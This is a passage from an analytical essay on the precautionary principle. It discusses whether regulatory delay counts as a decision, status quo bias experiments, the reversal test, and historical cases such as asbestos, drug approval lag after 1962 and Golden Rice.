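| Eight directives and regulations | 2 (offshore drilling, food flavourings) | 3 (hazardous substances in electronics, general food law, alien species in fish farming) | 3 (two on GMOs, one on pesticide machinery) |
| Seven decisions and judgments | 5 (including the Danish and Dutch food rules) | 2 (creosote, British beef) | 0 |

The laws are spread across the whole scale, and Garnett and Parsons conclude that legislators did not follow the Communication consistently. They found the courts more consistent, partly because judges build on earlier rulings. The courts also demanded stronger evidence. The main exception was the British beef case, where the feared harm was human death and the Court accepted weaker evidence of a link. Across the cases, the authorities tended to ask for less evidence when the threat to human health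 was severe. The full comparison of costs and benefits that the Commission recommends was rare. The laws often provided for a review but gave no guidance on what new information would justify one or who had to produce it.

We can't infer from fifteen cases how common any of this is, especially since the two researchers chose them to illustrate differences. The ratings are their own judgement, and at least one looks wrong. In 2008 the Council rejected a Commission proposal to allow antimicrobial washes for poultry carcasses, so the restriction stayed. The researchers list this decision as a weak application in which the Council rejected a ban. Syngenta, which was suing the Commission over neonicotinoids at the time, paid for the research. The article discloses the funding and states that the views are the authors' own.

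Their contrast between lenient judges and stricter legislators has another possible explanation. In three of the four judgments, a member state wanted stricter rules than the EU did and lost each time. In the fourth, over British beef, the EU had imposed the restriction and won. Pfizer and Bayer also lost against EU measures, and Italy's ban failed in Fidenato. Judges who want to keep the single market open would produce this pattern even if they had no settled view about how much evidence precaution requires. The case of creosote, a wood preservative, fits less well, since the Commission let the Netherlands keep stricter limits on it after the Dutch had shown a particular local risk.

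The Commission's procedure should also produce some variation. Proportionality calls for stricter measures where the harm would be worse, so identical scores for food flavourings and mad cow disease would be a sign of failure. The stronger criticism is that legislators seldom explain why one product needs field trials and another only a safety margin. Without those reasons, companies and consumer groups cannot tell whether the difference reflects the evidence or the politics when the law passed.

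## Whether delay is itself a decision

The European Commission's guidance treats doing nothing as a response that a regulator must explain. But if inaction can do harm, a principle that tells regulators to avoid possible harm ought to apply to inaction too. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought this was enough to defeat the strong version of the principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he defined that version as requiring regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argued that it "leads in no direction at all", because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. He did not claim that it leads to bad policies. He accepted weak versions, which he called a truism, as useful against anyone who demands proof before acting. He returned to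 the subject in a book, *Laws of Fear* (2005).

### Arsenic and the paralysis charge

One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. The Clinton administration wanted to lower the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. Estimates of the lives this would save ranged from five to 112 a year, and it would cost over $200 million a year. A strong version of the precautionary principle seems to require the lower limit. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had then dug wells with even worse water.

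Some researchers think expensive rules kill people by making them poorer, and Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7.25 million spent and one for every $15 million. At those rates, a $200 million rule would cause between 13 and 28 deaths a year, which is more than the lowest estimate of the lives it would save and far less than the highest. Sunstein does not vouch for either figure, and other economists think such deaths unlikely. But the strong principle requires only a plausible risk, so it counts against the rule as well as for it.

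Regulation can also deprive people of something useful, as slow approval of medicines does, or push them towards a dangerous substitute. Some replacements for asbestos, for example, are suspected carcinogens. Sunstein concludes that anyone who finds the strong principle helpful must be looking at only some of the risks. He says that people mind losing what they have more than missing out on a gain, and that many believe nature is benign and danger comes mainly from human meddling. They also worry much more about hazards that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about those that don't, such as heat waves.

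This would explain why countries are cautious about different things. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease in beef and donated blood. Sunstein considers this selectivity logically necessary, since no society can take strong precautions against every risk.

### Steel's reply, tried on nuclear power

Sunstein makes his charge by applying the principle first to the technology and then to the precaution. Steel accepts the second application and turns it into a test. He says a usable version of the principle must be proportionate, meaning both consistent and efficient. To be consistent, it must not recommend both for and against the same precaution. To be efficient, it must recommend cheaper precautions over more expensive ones.

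Nuclear power, another of Sunstein's examples, is a hard case for this reply because there are environmental dangers on both sides. One version of the principle sets the level of harm, H, at serious damage to health or the environment, the evidence required, E, at a plausible mechanism, and the remedy, R, at a ban. Under this version, reactors should be banned because an accident could contaminate a whole region. But if the country would burn coal instead, the smoke will damage people's lungs and the carbon dioxide will warm the climate, and the evidence for both is at least as good as the evidence about accidents. The ban therefore also meets H and E, so this version rules out its own remedy and fails Steel's test.

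The regulator could still require stronger containment buildings and keep reactors away from cities. These measures would make electricity more expensive, but they would cause nothing as bad as H as long as the extra cost did not drive utilities back to coal. The worry about accidents would then support a policy she can adopt. She could even keep the ban in a country that would replace its reactors with wind and hydroelectric power, provided those caused no serious harm. Whether a ban is consistent therefore depends on what would replace the reactors, which is an empirical question. A ban that leads to coal would remain inconsistent even if the regulator demanded better evidence, because the evidence against coal is so strong.

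Sunstein's charge therefore holds against versions that combine a low threshold of harm, weak evidence and a drastic remedy, but not against every version that requires action. He allowed that an amended principle could escape this charge, but thought it would lose what was distinctive about it and come to resemble a weighing of health benefits against health harms. He is half right, because Steel's test does make the regulator consider the harms of the precaution, as Sunstein wants, but doesn't make her add them up. She only has to decide whether, on the evidence, each harm reaches the threshold, and she can do that without knowing the probability of a meltdown or how many cancers are equivalent to a degree of warming.

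But the test is easy to cheat. Someone who wants to ban nuclear power could define H as contamination from a reactor. Coal plants cannot cause such contamination, so the ban passes. Consistency alone doesn't rule out this definition. To reject it, one has to argue that deaths from smoke should count as well as deaths from radiation, and so take a position on which results of a decision a regulator has to answer for.

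### The argument in premises

The case for treating delay as a decision can be put in three premises and a conclusion:

1. A regulator who is able to permit or forbid a technology chooses one or the other, whatever she does.
2. The foreseeable results of not permitting it are results of her choice.
3. The status quo has no special standing merely because it exists.
4. Delaying the technology therefore needs the same justification as approving it.

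People usually direct this argument at slow approval, but it applies equally to slow restriction. If the solvent is already on sale and the regulator waits two years for a third rat study before restricting it, she has chosen two more years of leaks. She could foresee the results, and the solvent's existing use in workshops does not excuse them. Whether a slow regulator delays approval or restriction depends on whether her country requires prior authorisation, and it would be odd if she had to defend her slowness under one system but not the other.

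Delays in regulation have often escaped the demand for justification. Sunstein cites a 1998 poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem. Those who agreed treated unrestricted emissions as a default that needed no defence. According to the policy analyst René von Schomberg (2006), in *The precautionary principle and its normative challenges*, politicians could once cite lasting disagreement among scientists as a reason, or an excuse, for doing nothing. The precautionary principle made that harder. A drug company that complains about years lost to testing relies on the premise that delay does harm, which also counts against a chemical company's request for more research before any restriction. The chemical company's premise, that action should wait for more evidence, likewise supports longer drug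 testing.

### Whether a regulator always chooses

A regulator's delay is a choice only if she has the power to decide and knows there is something to decide. If no law covers the solvent, the legislators are the ones delaying. If nobody has thought to ask what the solvent does to river insects, nobody has chosen to ignore the insects, although someone may have chosen not to look. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) point out in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* that people must often recognise that a decision exists before they can make it, and that the status quo is even more likely to prevail when they don't.

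An agency may also receive more applications than its staff can examine. Suppose it can examine 40 chemicals a year and receives 400 applications. The staff decide which to examine first, and whoever sets their budget decides how many must wait, so it would be unfair to say that the staff decided separately to keep each of the other 360 off the market. The order and the budget both need reasons, but a sensible order of priority could justify all 360 delays at once.

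Regulators also have options other than permitting or forbidding a product. Von Schomberg lists monitoring, limited licences and labelling among the possible precautions, and he warns that categorical bans may stop people from learning about a product. So a regulator who puts off a decision on the solvent also passes up the chance to require sealed vats or allow a trial in ten workshops. If a limited licence would have been better than either delay or outright approval, comparing delay only with approval makes the delay look better than it was.

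### Acts and omissions

Many people think it is worse to cause a harm than to let one happen. If they are right, harm from refusing a technology may matter less than harm from approving it. The philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) described a case similar to that of the solvent. A hospital could save five patients by making a certain gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, who cannot be moved. Most people think the hospital must not make the gas, even though more patients die if it refuses. Foot explained such judgements by arguing that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to aid them. On this view, a regulator who approves the solvent and pollutes a well has done something worse than one who refuses it and lets a workshop burn.

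Sunstein and his fellow lawyer Adrian Vermeule (2005) deny that governments can excuse inaction by distinguishing between acting and failing to act. Their article, *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, considers what would follow if each execution deterred several murders, as some economists then claimed, though others disputed it. A private person who does nothing may simply be leaving others alone, but they argue that a government can't do that, because it always has some policy on what people may do to each other and what happens to those who break the rules. If executions deter murder, a state without them has chosen a policy under which more people die. Carol Steiker, also a lawyer, replied that deliberately killing a prisoner is a different kind of wrong from failing to stop someone else from committing murder, even when a government does the killing.

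Steiker's reply is persuasive where the state itself does the killing, but regulators of technology are seldom in that position. When a regulator approves the solvent, the company sells it and the workshops spill it, so she is largely allowing harm. When she refuses, she actively blocks a benefit, because she will fine anyone who sells the solvent without permission. A bystander who pulls away a rope thrown to a drowning man does worse than one who walks past, and keeping an effective medicine from a willing patient resembles pulling away the rope. So even people who accept Foot's distinction cannot put all the blame on approval.

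They can still distinguish between people who take a risk for their own benefit, such as a patient taking a medicine, and people who bear a risk for somebody else's benefit, such as a household near a leaking workshop. Protecting people from one another is one of the state's main purposes. That may be a good reason to give extra weight to the wells, but it doesn't justify ignoring the fires.

Fairness requires holding harms and benefits to the same standard of evidence. Defenders of delay sometimes say that a new technology's benefits are too speculative to count as foreseeable. Sunstein notes, for example, that genetically modified crops promise cheaper and more nutritious food in poor countries, but he does not claim that they are certain to deliver it. But if one positive rat study is enough to put cancer on the list, then one pilot scheme in which workshops had fewer fires is enough to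 put fires on it.

Some foreseeable effects of a regulator's decision fall on people it doesn't answer to. The European Community set strict limits on aflatoxin, a carcinogen that moulds produce in nuts and grain. According to figures Sunstein reports, the limits would prevent about one death a year in the EU, where liver cancer kills 33,000 people annually. World Bank economists estimated that the limits would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the EU by 64%. The farmers' losses result from the European decision, even though they would not appear in European health records or budgets.

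### Experiments on the status quo

If people tend to prefer the status quo simply because it is the status quo, officials who feel sure that waiting is the safe course have some reason to doubt themselves. Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested for this tendency by giving a questionnaire to 486 students in economics classes at Boston University and Harvard. More than three-quarters were in the first year of a business degree. The students were unpaid, and each saw only one version of any question.

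In one question, students imagined they had inherited money from a great-uncle and had to choose among shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some read a neutral version, in which the inheritance was cash. Others read that the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four investments, and that the taxes and fees for moving it would be insignificant. A student who cared only about the investments should have made the same choice in both versions. Municipal bonds were chosen by 32% of students in the neutral version, 47% when the money was already in municipal bonds, and 21% when it was in something else.

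The groups were small (only 19 students read the version with the money already in municipal bonds), but the pattern recurred across questions about budgets, jobs and other matters. Pooling the answers, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an option's share of choices was about 0.83 times its neutral share when another option was the status quo, and about 17 percentage points higher than that when it was the status quo itself. An option that would win half the choices against a single rival on neutral terms would therefore get about 59% as the status quo, leaving the rival with about 41%. Unpopular options gained the most from being the status quo, and people with strong preferences showed less of the bias.

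In one question, the students acted as water commissioner during a drought and had to divide water between a town and its farmers, with detailed figures on what each needed. They also read how much the previous commissioner had given the town in an earlier drought. When he had given it 100,000 acre-feet, the students gave it 153,000 on average, and when he had given it 300,000, they gave it 200,000. The precedent influenced their decisions, but so did the figures on need.

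In a preregistered study, *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with 627 Americans recruited online. They found the bias again in the questions about budgets, investments and jobs, but no substantial support for it in a choice of car colour. The original results for colour were also uneven. In the choice between tan and white, fewer students picked tan when it was the status quo (40%) than when white was (52%).

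Students answering hypothetical questions may be a poor guide to people with something at stake, but there is also some evidence from real arrangements. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found status quo bias in the health plans that Harvard employees chose and in how university teachers divided their retirement savings. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each group chose among the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with reliable service and 58% of those with unreliable service wanted to keep what they had. Fewer than 6% in either group preferred the other group's arrangement. The survey does not prove that anyone was irrational, because the customers with poor service may already have bought candles and generators.

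People's choices also depend on which baseline the question suggests. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Bostrom and Ord recount, a disease was expected to kill 600 people. 72% of participants preferred a programme that would save 200 of them for certain to a gamble that might save everyone, but only 22% preferred the same programme when it was described as letting 400 die. Similarly, a regulator may feel differently when told that the solvent would prevent fires than when told that refusing it would allow them.

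None of these studies shows that a particular regulator is biased, since keeping the status quo is sometimes the right choice. They also don't support the idea that the bias always favours caution. Once a product is on the market, it is part of the status quo, and the same bias protects it from new rules.

### The reversal tests

The philosophers Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test to detect when an argument rests on attachment to the status quo. It applies to things that vary by degree, such as the length of a safety study. Suppose the law requires a two-year rat study, and officials object that shortening it to one year would make things worse. They should then consider extending it to three years. If they would welcome that, they are not attached to the status quo. If they think three years would also be worse, they believe that the present length is better than anything shorter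 or longer, and they have to explain why. Few of the many possible lengths can be better than all their neighbours, so the legal requirement is unlikely to be one of them by accident. If the officials have no explanation, they have reason to suspect themselves of bias.

There is a good reason to run rat tumour studies for two years. Many tumours appear only late in a rat's life, and few laboratory rats live much beyond two years, so a one-year study would miss many tumours and a third year would add little. The toxicologists' safety factor of 100 is harder to defend. There are good reasons for having some factor, but it is hard to explain why it should be 100 rather than 50 or 200, except that 100 is a round number.

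Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test for a debate about human enhancement. One of their examples is a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, which worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them. The Council noticed that the same concern might be a reason to shorten lives. It said that it would not favour doing so and that the present lifespan was not ideal either, but did not pursue the subject further. Under the reversal test, it still had to explain why a change in either direction would be bad.

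Someone who opposes change in either direction can point to the cost of changing. Americans might do better with metric units, but converting every road sign and tool could cost more than it is worth. Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant to take such costs into account. In their example, a poison gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it, and surely people should take it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than they were before it came. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. So higher intelligence cannot be bad on balance, and it would have been good to use the therapy even if there had never been any poison.

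The same steps apply to waiting times. Suppose a chemicals agency takes four years to review each application. It could save a year by accepting studies made for foreign regulators, but its officials say that three years would be too short and five too long. Then a disease among laboratory rats threatens to add a year to every study, and the officials accept foreign studies to keep the wait at four years. Later the rats recover, and the wait is about to fall to three years. If four years is better than three, the agency should now hold each application for an extra year. If nobody would defend that, the shorter wait was always acceptable, and the agency should have accepted foreign studies from the start.

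The officials could reasonably say that once the rats have recovered, the agency should return to domestic studies because these are better. Their objection would then be about the quality of the evidence, and they should argue for the extra year on that ground. Bostrom and Ord accept that this kind of reasoning can favor the status quo. If something were about to make everyone shorter, they say, we might give people growth hormone to prevent it, and stop once the danger had passed. Continuing would make people four inches taller, which has no obvious benefit to set against the cost of refitting buildings and vehicles.

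The tests do not apply directly to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to allow the solvent at all, because there is no opposite direction to consider. They are also less conclusive about large changes. It would be a coincidence if the present value were better than everything very close to it, but much less of one if it were better than two values far away on either side. The tests are therefore poorly suited to a technology that would change many things at once. Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than its inventors thought, and that defenders of the status quo can satisfy it in a way the inventors overlooked. The tests also compare only consequences, so they leave open whether there is a duty not to expose people to harm.

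### Defences of the status quo

The simplest reason to prefer an existing technology is the cost of switching. Workshops that change solvents may have to buy new vats and retrain their staff. They pay these costs once, while the benefit may continue for decades. The cost also depends on timing. A workshop whose vats have worn out must buy new ones anyway, so if a regulator makes it wait to switch, it may have to buy vats for the old solvent and then replace them for the new one.

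Another argument is that people have adapted to existing hazards. People in workshops know that the old solvent catches fire and keep extinguishers nearby, insurers have figures for the losses, and doctors know how to treat the burns. Nobody has had a chance to learn how to live with the new solvent. This is a good reason to expect more trouble from a new hazard than from an old one of the same size, but it would hardly make up for the difference if the old hazard were much larger.

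Bostrom and Ord examine a biological form of this argument, which holds that evolution has already set human traits at their best values. They answer that our surroundings have changed since those traits evolved, that evolution may never have found the best values, and that it selects for offspring rather than happiness. Something similar is true of institutions. A safety rule written for open vats may have worked well at the time but work badly now that most workshops use closed ones.

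Another defence of delay is based on consent. People near the workshops have not agreed to have a new chemical in their wells, and anyone put at risk for another person's profit can reasonably ask to be consulted. But few of them agreed to the old hazards either, and the workers who would be safer with the new solvent have not agreed to do without it. A strict right to refuse every risk would also let any household stop its neighbours from driving. Consent is more useful for deciding which risks need more care. A warning label may be enough for a product that endangers only those who choose to use it, but it does not protect someone who drinks from a polluted well.

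The philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) went further in *Rescuing Conservatism*, arguing that we have reason to keep existing valuable things even when we could replace them with somewhat better ones. College fellows who would knock down a fine old library as soon as an architect offered a slightly finer one do not seem to care about the library they have, though they may care about having a good one. Cohen, a socialist, did not think existing injustices deserved the same protection.

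Jacob Nebel used Cohen's idea in a 2015 article to argue that a bias towards the status quo can be fully rational. Bostrom and Ord mention an experiment in which students received either a mug or a large bar of chocolate at random and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had. If preferences should depend only on the qualities of mugs and chocolate, many of these students made a mistake. On Nebel's view, they may not have, because a person may have a reason to keep a particular valuable thing that would not have been a reason to acquire it.

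Even if Cohen and Nebel are right, their reasons apply only to the parts of the status quo that have value of their own. An unspoilt valley or a traditional craft may have such value, but few people would value a drum of flammable solvent for its own sake. They must also decide how much weight existing value carries, because saving the old library would not justify letting people die in a fire.

### The same justification, but not the same answer

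These objections change the argument but do not defeat it. A regulator is responsible for a delay if she had the power to act and could have seen the need. She may sometimes have good reasons to favour the status quo, but she still owes the people affected an explanation of those reasons. This conclusion is more modest than what critics of precaution often claim.

Calling delay a decision does not imply that it is wrong. The regulator with the two rat studies has to make the same comparison whether she approves the solvent or holds it back, but the lower of the two toxicologists' estimates favours approval and the higher one favours refusal.

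It also does not follow that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. They are already unequal in the solvent example, and a regulator who thinks it especially wrong to endanger people who gain nothing from the solvent could count the loss from cancer double. She would then allow the sale only if the probability of cancer were below about 5%, instead of 10%. Someone else may think this is too cautious, but both would have counted the fires, and their disagreement would be about how much a polluted well matters.

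The burden of proof need not be equal either. There are good reasons to make a company prove its case before selling, but a legislator who imposes that requirement should consider the harm it can cause. A regulator who then holds back the solvent for two years should be able to say what the third study might show, how the result would change her decision, and how many fires she expects in the meantime.

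## What mistaken delay and mistaken permission have cost

Historians can study mistaken permission by tracing the warnings about a harmful product and counting the people it injured. Mistaken delay leaves no such record, so economists have to estimate what would have happened if people had been able to use a useful product while it was held back.

The best-known collection of mistaken permissions is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which contains 14 case studies, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. A second volume, published in January 2013, added 20 more, including leaded petrol and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, as IISD (2013) reported. Specialists described the first warnings, the authorities' response and the consequences of the delay. Every case in the first volume is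 a hazard that the authorities ignored and that proved real, so there is no comparison group. Such histories help explain how warnings come to be ignored, but we can't use them to estimate how often warnings turn out to be right.

### Asbestos, 1898 to 1999

Gee and Greenberg's chapter, *Asbestos*, is mainly about Britain. Companies began mining asbestos at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers were making more than 100 products from it. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. Under a microscope the particles looked sharp and jagged, like glass. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old patient who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom.

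Murray described this patient to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were now taking considerable trouble to control dust. Nobody checked the patient's story, and the inquiry left asbestos-related illness off its list of industrial diseases. In the same year, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked with asbestos textiles. British officials investigated twice more in the next eleven years and found too little evidence to go further. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

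In the first proper health study of asbestos workers, in 1930, British government inspectors examined 363 people and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in a quarter of them. Among those who had worked with asbestos for twenty years or more, the share was two-thirds. The true figures were probably higher, because the study left out anyone who had already stopped working through illness. Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process and led to only two prosecutions by 1968.

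Meanwhile researchers had linked asbestos to cancer. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at a Rochdale factory had ten times the expected rate of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, and traced all but two to earlier contact with asbestos. Some of the patients had been exposed only by playing on waste dumps as children. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause, yet Britain brought in an exposure limit after 1969 that did not account for cancer. The government banned all asbestos in 1998, a century after Deane's report, with effect from the following year.

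In 2001, Gee and Greenberg expected asbestos to cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over 35 years. They cite a Dutch government estimate of 52,600 victims in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030. A study for Greenpeace estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965, when the evidence on mesothelioma was already widely accepted, would have spared about 34,000 of them compared with the actual ban in 1993. Greenpeace is not a neutral client, and the figure depends on how quickly builders could have found substitutes. Substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s, and many American oil refineries had used mineral wool since the 1940s.

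Asbestos also saved lives. A writer in 1919 claimed that it could have prevented 95% of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires in the 1870s and 1880s. As late as 1967, *The Lancet* said that asbestos could save more lives than it endangered, but gave little evidence that nothing else would do the same job. A ban in 1898 might well have been a mistake. But Deane's report would have justified better ventilation and a count of deaths among asbestos workers, both of which inspectors could have arranged at the time.

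After 1930 nobody could seriously doubt that the dust caused asbestosis, so the weak rules and lack of prosecutions were failures to act on proven harm. The remaining uncertainty, about cancer and lower doses, was unusually hard to resolve because the diseases take ten to forty years to appear. By the time a study found them, factories had usually reduced the dust, and their owners could say that current conditions were safe. Nobody could check that claim for another twenty years or more, and by then the owners could make it again. A regulator who waits for proof about present conditions will always act a generation late on a hazard like this one.

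### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The editors of the 2001 volume asked industry for examples of over-regulation and received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner made a more thorough search in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They looked for claims of over-regulation in books, articles and websites, interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and listed 88 alleged false alarms. They then compared each allegation with the latest reviews by international scientific bodies or, where there were none, with reviews by national agencies or in journals.

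To count as a regulatory false positive, a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist. Only four cases passed. Adding up the verdicts in their list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
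| "The jury is still out" | 32 | genetically modified organisms |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | food irradiation |

Governments held back or discouraged a product in only two of the four cases. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, had to carry a cancer warning in the United States from 1977 because it caused bladder tumours in rats, by a mechanism that scientists now think does not apply to people. American regulators also withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after studies found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young, and they approved no further uses for years. A World Health Organization review in 1981 found irradiated food safe. The American agriculture department later estimated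 that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner think that consumers lost little, since better hygiene could achieve the same thing, but that possibility did not help anyone who caught salmonella in the meantime.

In the other two cases, the precaution was something the government did. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize against a crop disease that turned out much milder than the year before. In 1976, after a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and one died, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. Some 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, and six deaths. The syndrome was at least five times as common among the vaccinated as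 among everyone else. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until an epidemic appeared, but the committee never really discussed the idea.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". Their check weakens the critics' lists of unfounded scares, which included second-hand smoke, PCBs and the destruction of the ozone layer. But it doesn't establish which error is more common. Under their definition, a case with disputed evidence can't count as a false positive, however costly the restriction, and 32 of the 88 cases had disputed evidence. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

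A restriction can be mistaken even when the risk is real. Hansen and Tickner correctly list aflatoxin as a real risk, but Europe's strict limits on it may still harm African farmers more than they help Europeans. Hansen and Tickner asked whether the hazard existed rather than whether the rule did more good than harm, so they could not have found this kind of mistake.

The method also could not detect technologies that nobody developed, because it listed only cases that somebody had written about. If a company abandons a promising compound because it expects approval to take ten years, there is no scare or ban, and usually no article. To find such losses, researchers have to compare the number of new products with an estimate of how many would have appeared under different rules.

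### Drugs that arrived late or never

The economist Sam Peltzman attempted such a comparison for American medicines. Until 1962, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to object. That year Congress passed amendments that also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over tests on people. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) counted the new drugs containing a chemical never sold before, and found about 41 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

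Something other than the law could have caused the fall, so he used a simple model to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. He assumed that companies want a certain stock of drugs, N*, which grows with the market for prescriptions and doctors' services. Each year they close a fraction k of the gap between N* and the existing stock, N, so the number of new drugs is n = k(N* − N). Using data for 1948 to 1962, he estimated k at about two-thirds, and the model reproduced most of the ups and downs of those years. It predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than actually appeared. Britain, which had no such amendments, can be used as a check. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

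Peltzman examined whether the drugs missing after 1962 would have been useless anyway. He reasoned that if exaggerated claims had misled doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs would have dropped as the doctors gained experience, but they hardly did. He also checked the American Medical Association's evaluations, which cast some doubt on 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 and on 9 of 94 from 1964–70. That suggests the amendments did some good. Even on pessimistic assumptions, though, they saved patients at most about $150 million a year on poor drugs, and he thought less than half of that was realistic. He estimated the losses at $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never arrived and about $50 million in higher prices. The net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all American spending on medicines.

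The weakest step in Peltzman's analysis is his use of sales to measure what a drug is worth. Doctors choose prescription drugs but don't pay for them. At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson cited a drug that doctors prescribed often, although most experts thought they should hardly use it. Peltzman's model also uses only 15 years of data. The FDA objected that the number of truly important drugs had held steady for 22 years. Seidman recounts in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that Peltzman replied that the agency's idea of importance was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a statistically significant change.

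His estimates also omit a benefit that is hard to price. Greene and Podolsky (2012) credit the amendments with laying the groundwork for the system of phased clinical trials that has since produced most of American medicine's knowledge about treatments. Doctors everywhere can use a trial's results, even when the drug fails.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared individual drugs instead of totals. He listed those that had reached Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971, reviewed the medical evidence on most of them, and asked doctors in both countries for their opinions. He concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution. For example, the FDA approved no drugs for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while new ones continued to appear in Britain, according to *Rx: More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979), an article in *Regulation*, then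 the magazine of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets.

Some of this delay came from within the FDA rather than from the law. FDA staff told Seidman that one official with the power to block heart drugs distrusted whatever companies told him and thought there were enough drugs already. The FDA approved no new drug for the heart or circulation between 1968 and 1972. The agency's managers eventually acted to clear the bottleneck, and by 1974 Wardell told Congress that the situation had improved markedly, with the same amendments still in force.

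Critics said Americans were missing drugs such as practolol and oxprenolol, which slow the heart and which some patients with asthma tolerated better than the American alternative. But practolol damaged the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s. A drug cited as evidence of mistaken delay had become an example of mistaken permission. Wardell relied on what doctors knew at the time, so his method could not have detected this harm. One drug doesn't refute his overall finding, but any tally of drug lag made soon after approval will include some drugs that are later withdrawn, and will count their absence as a loss to patients.

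### Paying for faster decisions

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency promised quicker reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, used the change to weigh speed against safety. They estimated that the economic gain from getting drugs to market sooner was equivalent to saving 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life.

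They call the second figure an extreme upper bound, because it assumes that every withdrawal was due to the faster reviews and that none of the withdrawn drugs helped anyone. Both assumptions favor critics of faster reviews. But the figure leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, including harm that nobody had noticed yet, so it isn't strictly an upper bound. The life-years saved were also converted from a sum of money, not counted from patients who lived longer. Philipson and Sun later put the gain at $18–31 billion and the cost in safety at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion, so the gain was still larger, but by a smaller margin.

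*Peltzman Revisited* applies similar reasoning to the Covid-19 vaccines and finds that accelerated approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Thousands of people were dying every day, so each week of delay meant more preventable deaths. Few drugs are so urgent, so this result is weak evidence about how fast an agency should approve another blood-pressure pill.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is the crop that critics of precaution mention most often. Its inventors added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills large numbers of children in poor countries. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade by not approving the rice, assuming it was available from the early 2000s.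 They also calculated that, for waiting to make sense, the government must have believed approval would cost about $199 million a year.

This comparison assumes that farmers could have grown the rice and that enough people would have eaten it. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover (2016), who study agriculture in developing countries, replied that the rice was not ready. The first version, published in 2000, contained little beta-carotene. A second, in 2005, contained up to 23 times as much. But in field trials in the Philippines, the leading line yielded less than local varieties. Researchers in India found that the inserted DNA had disrupted one of this line's own genes, which left the plants stunted and pale. Breeders had to switch to another line.

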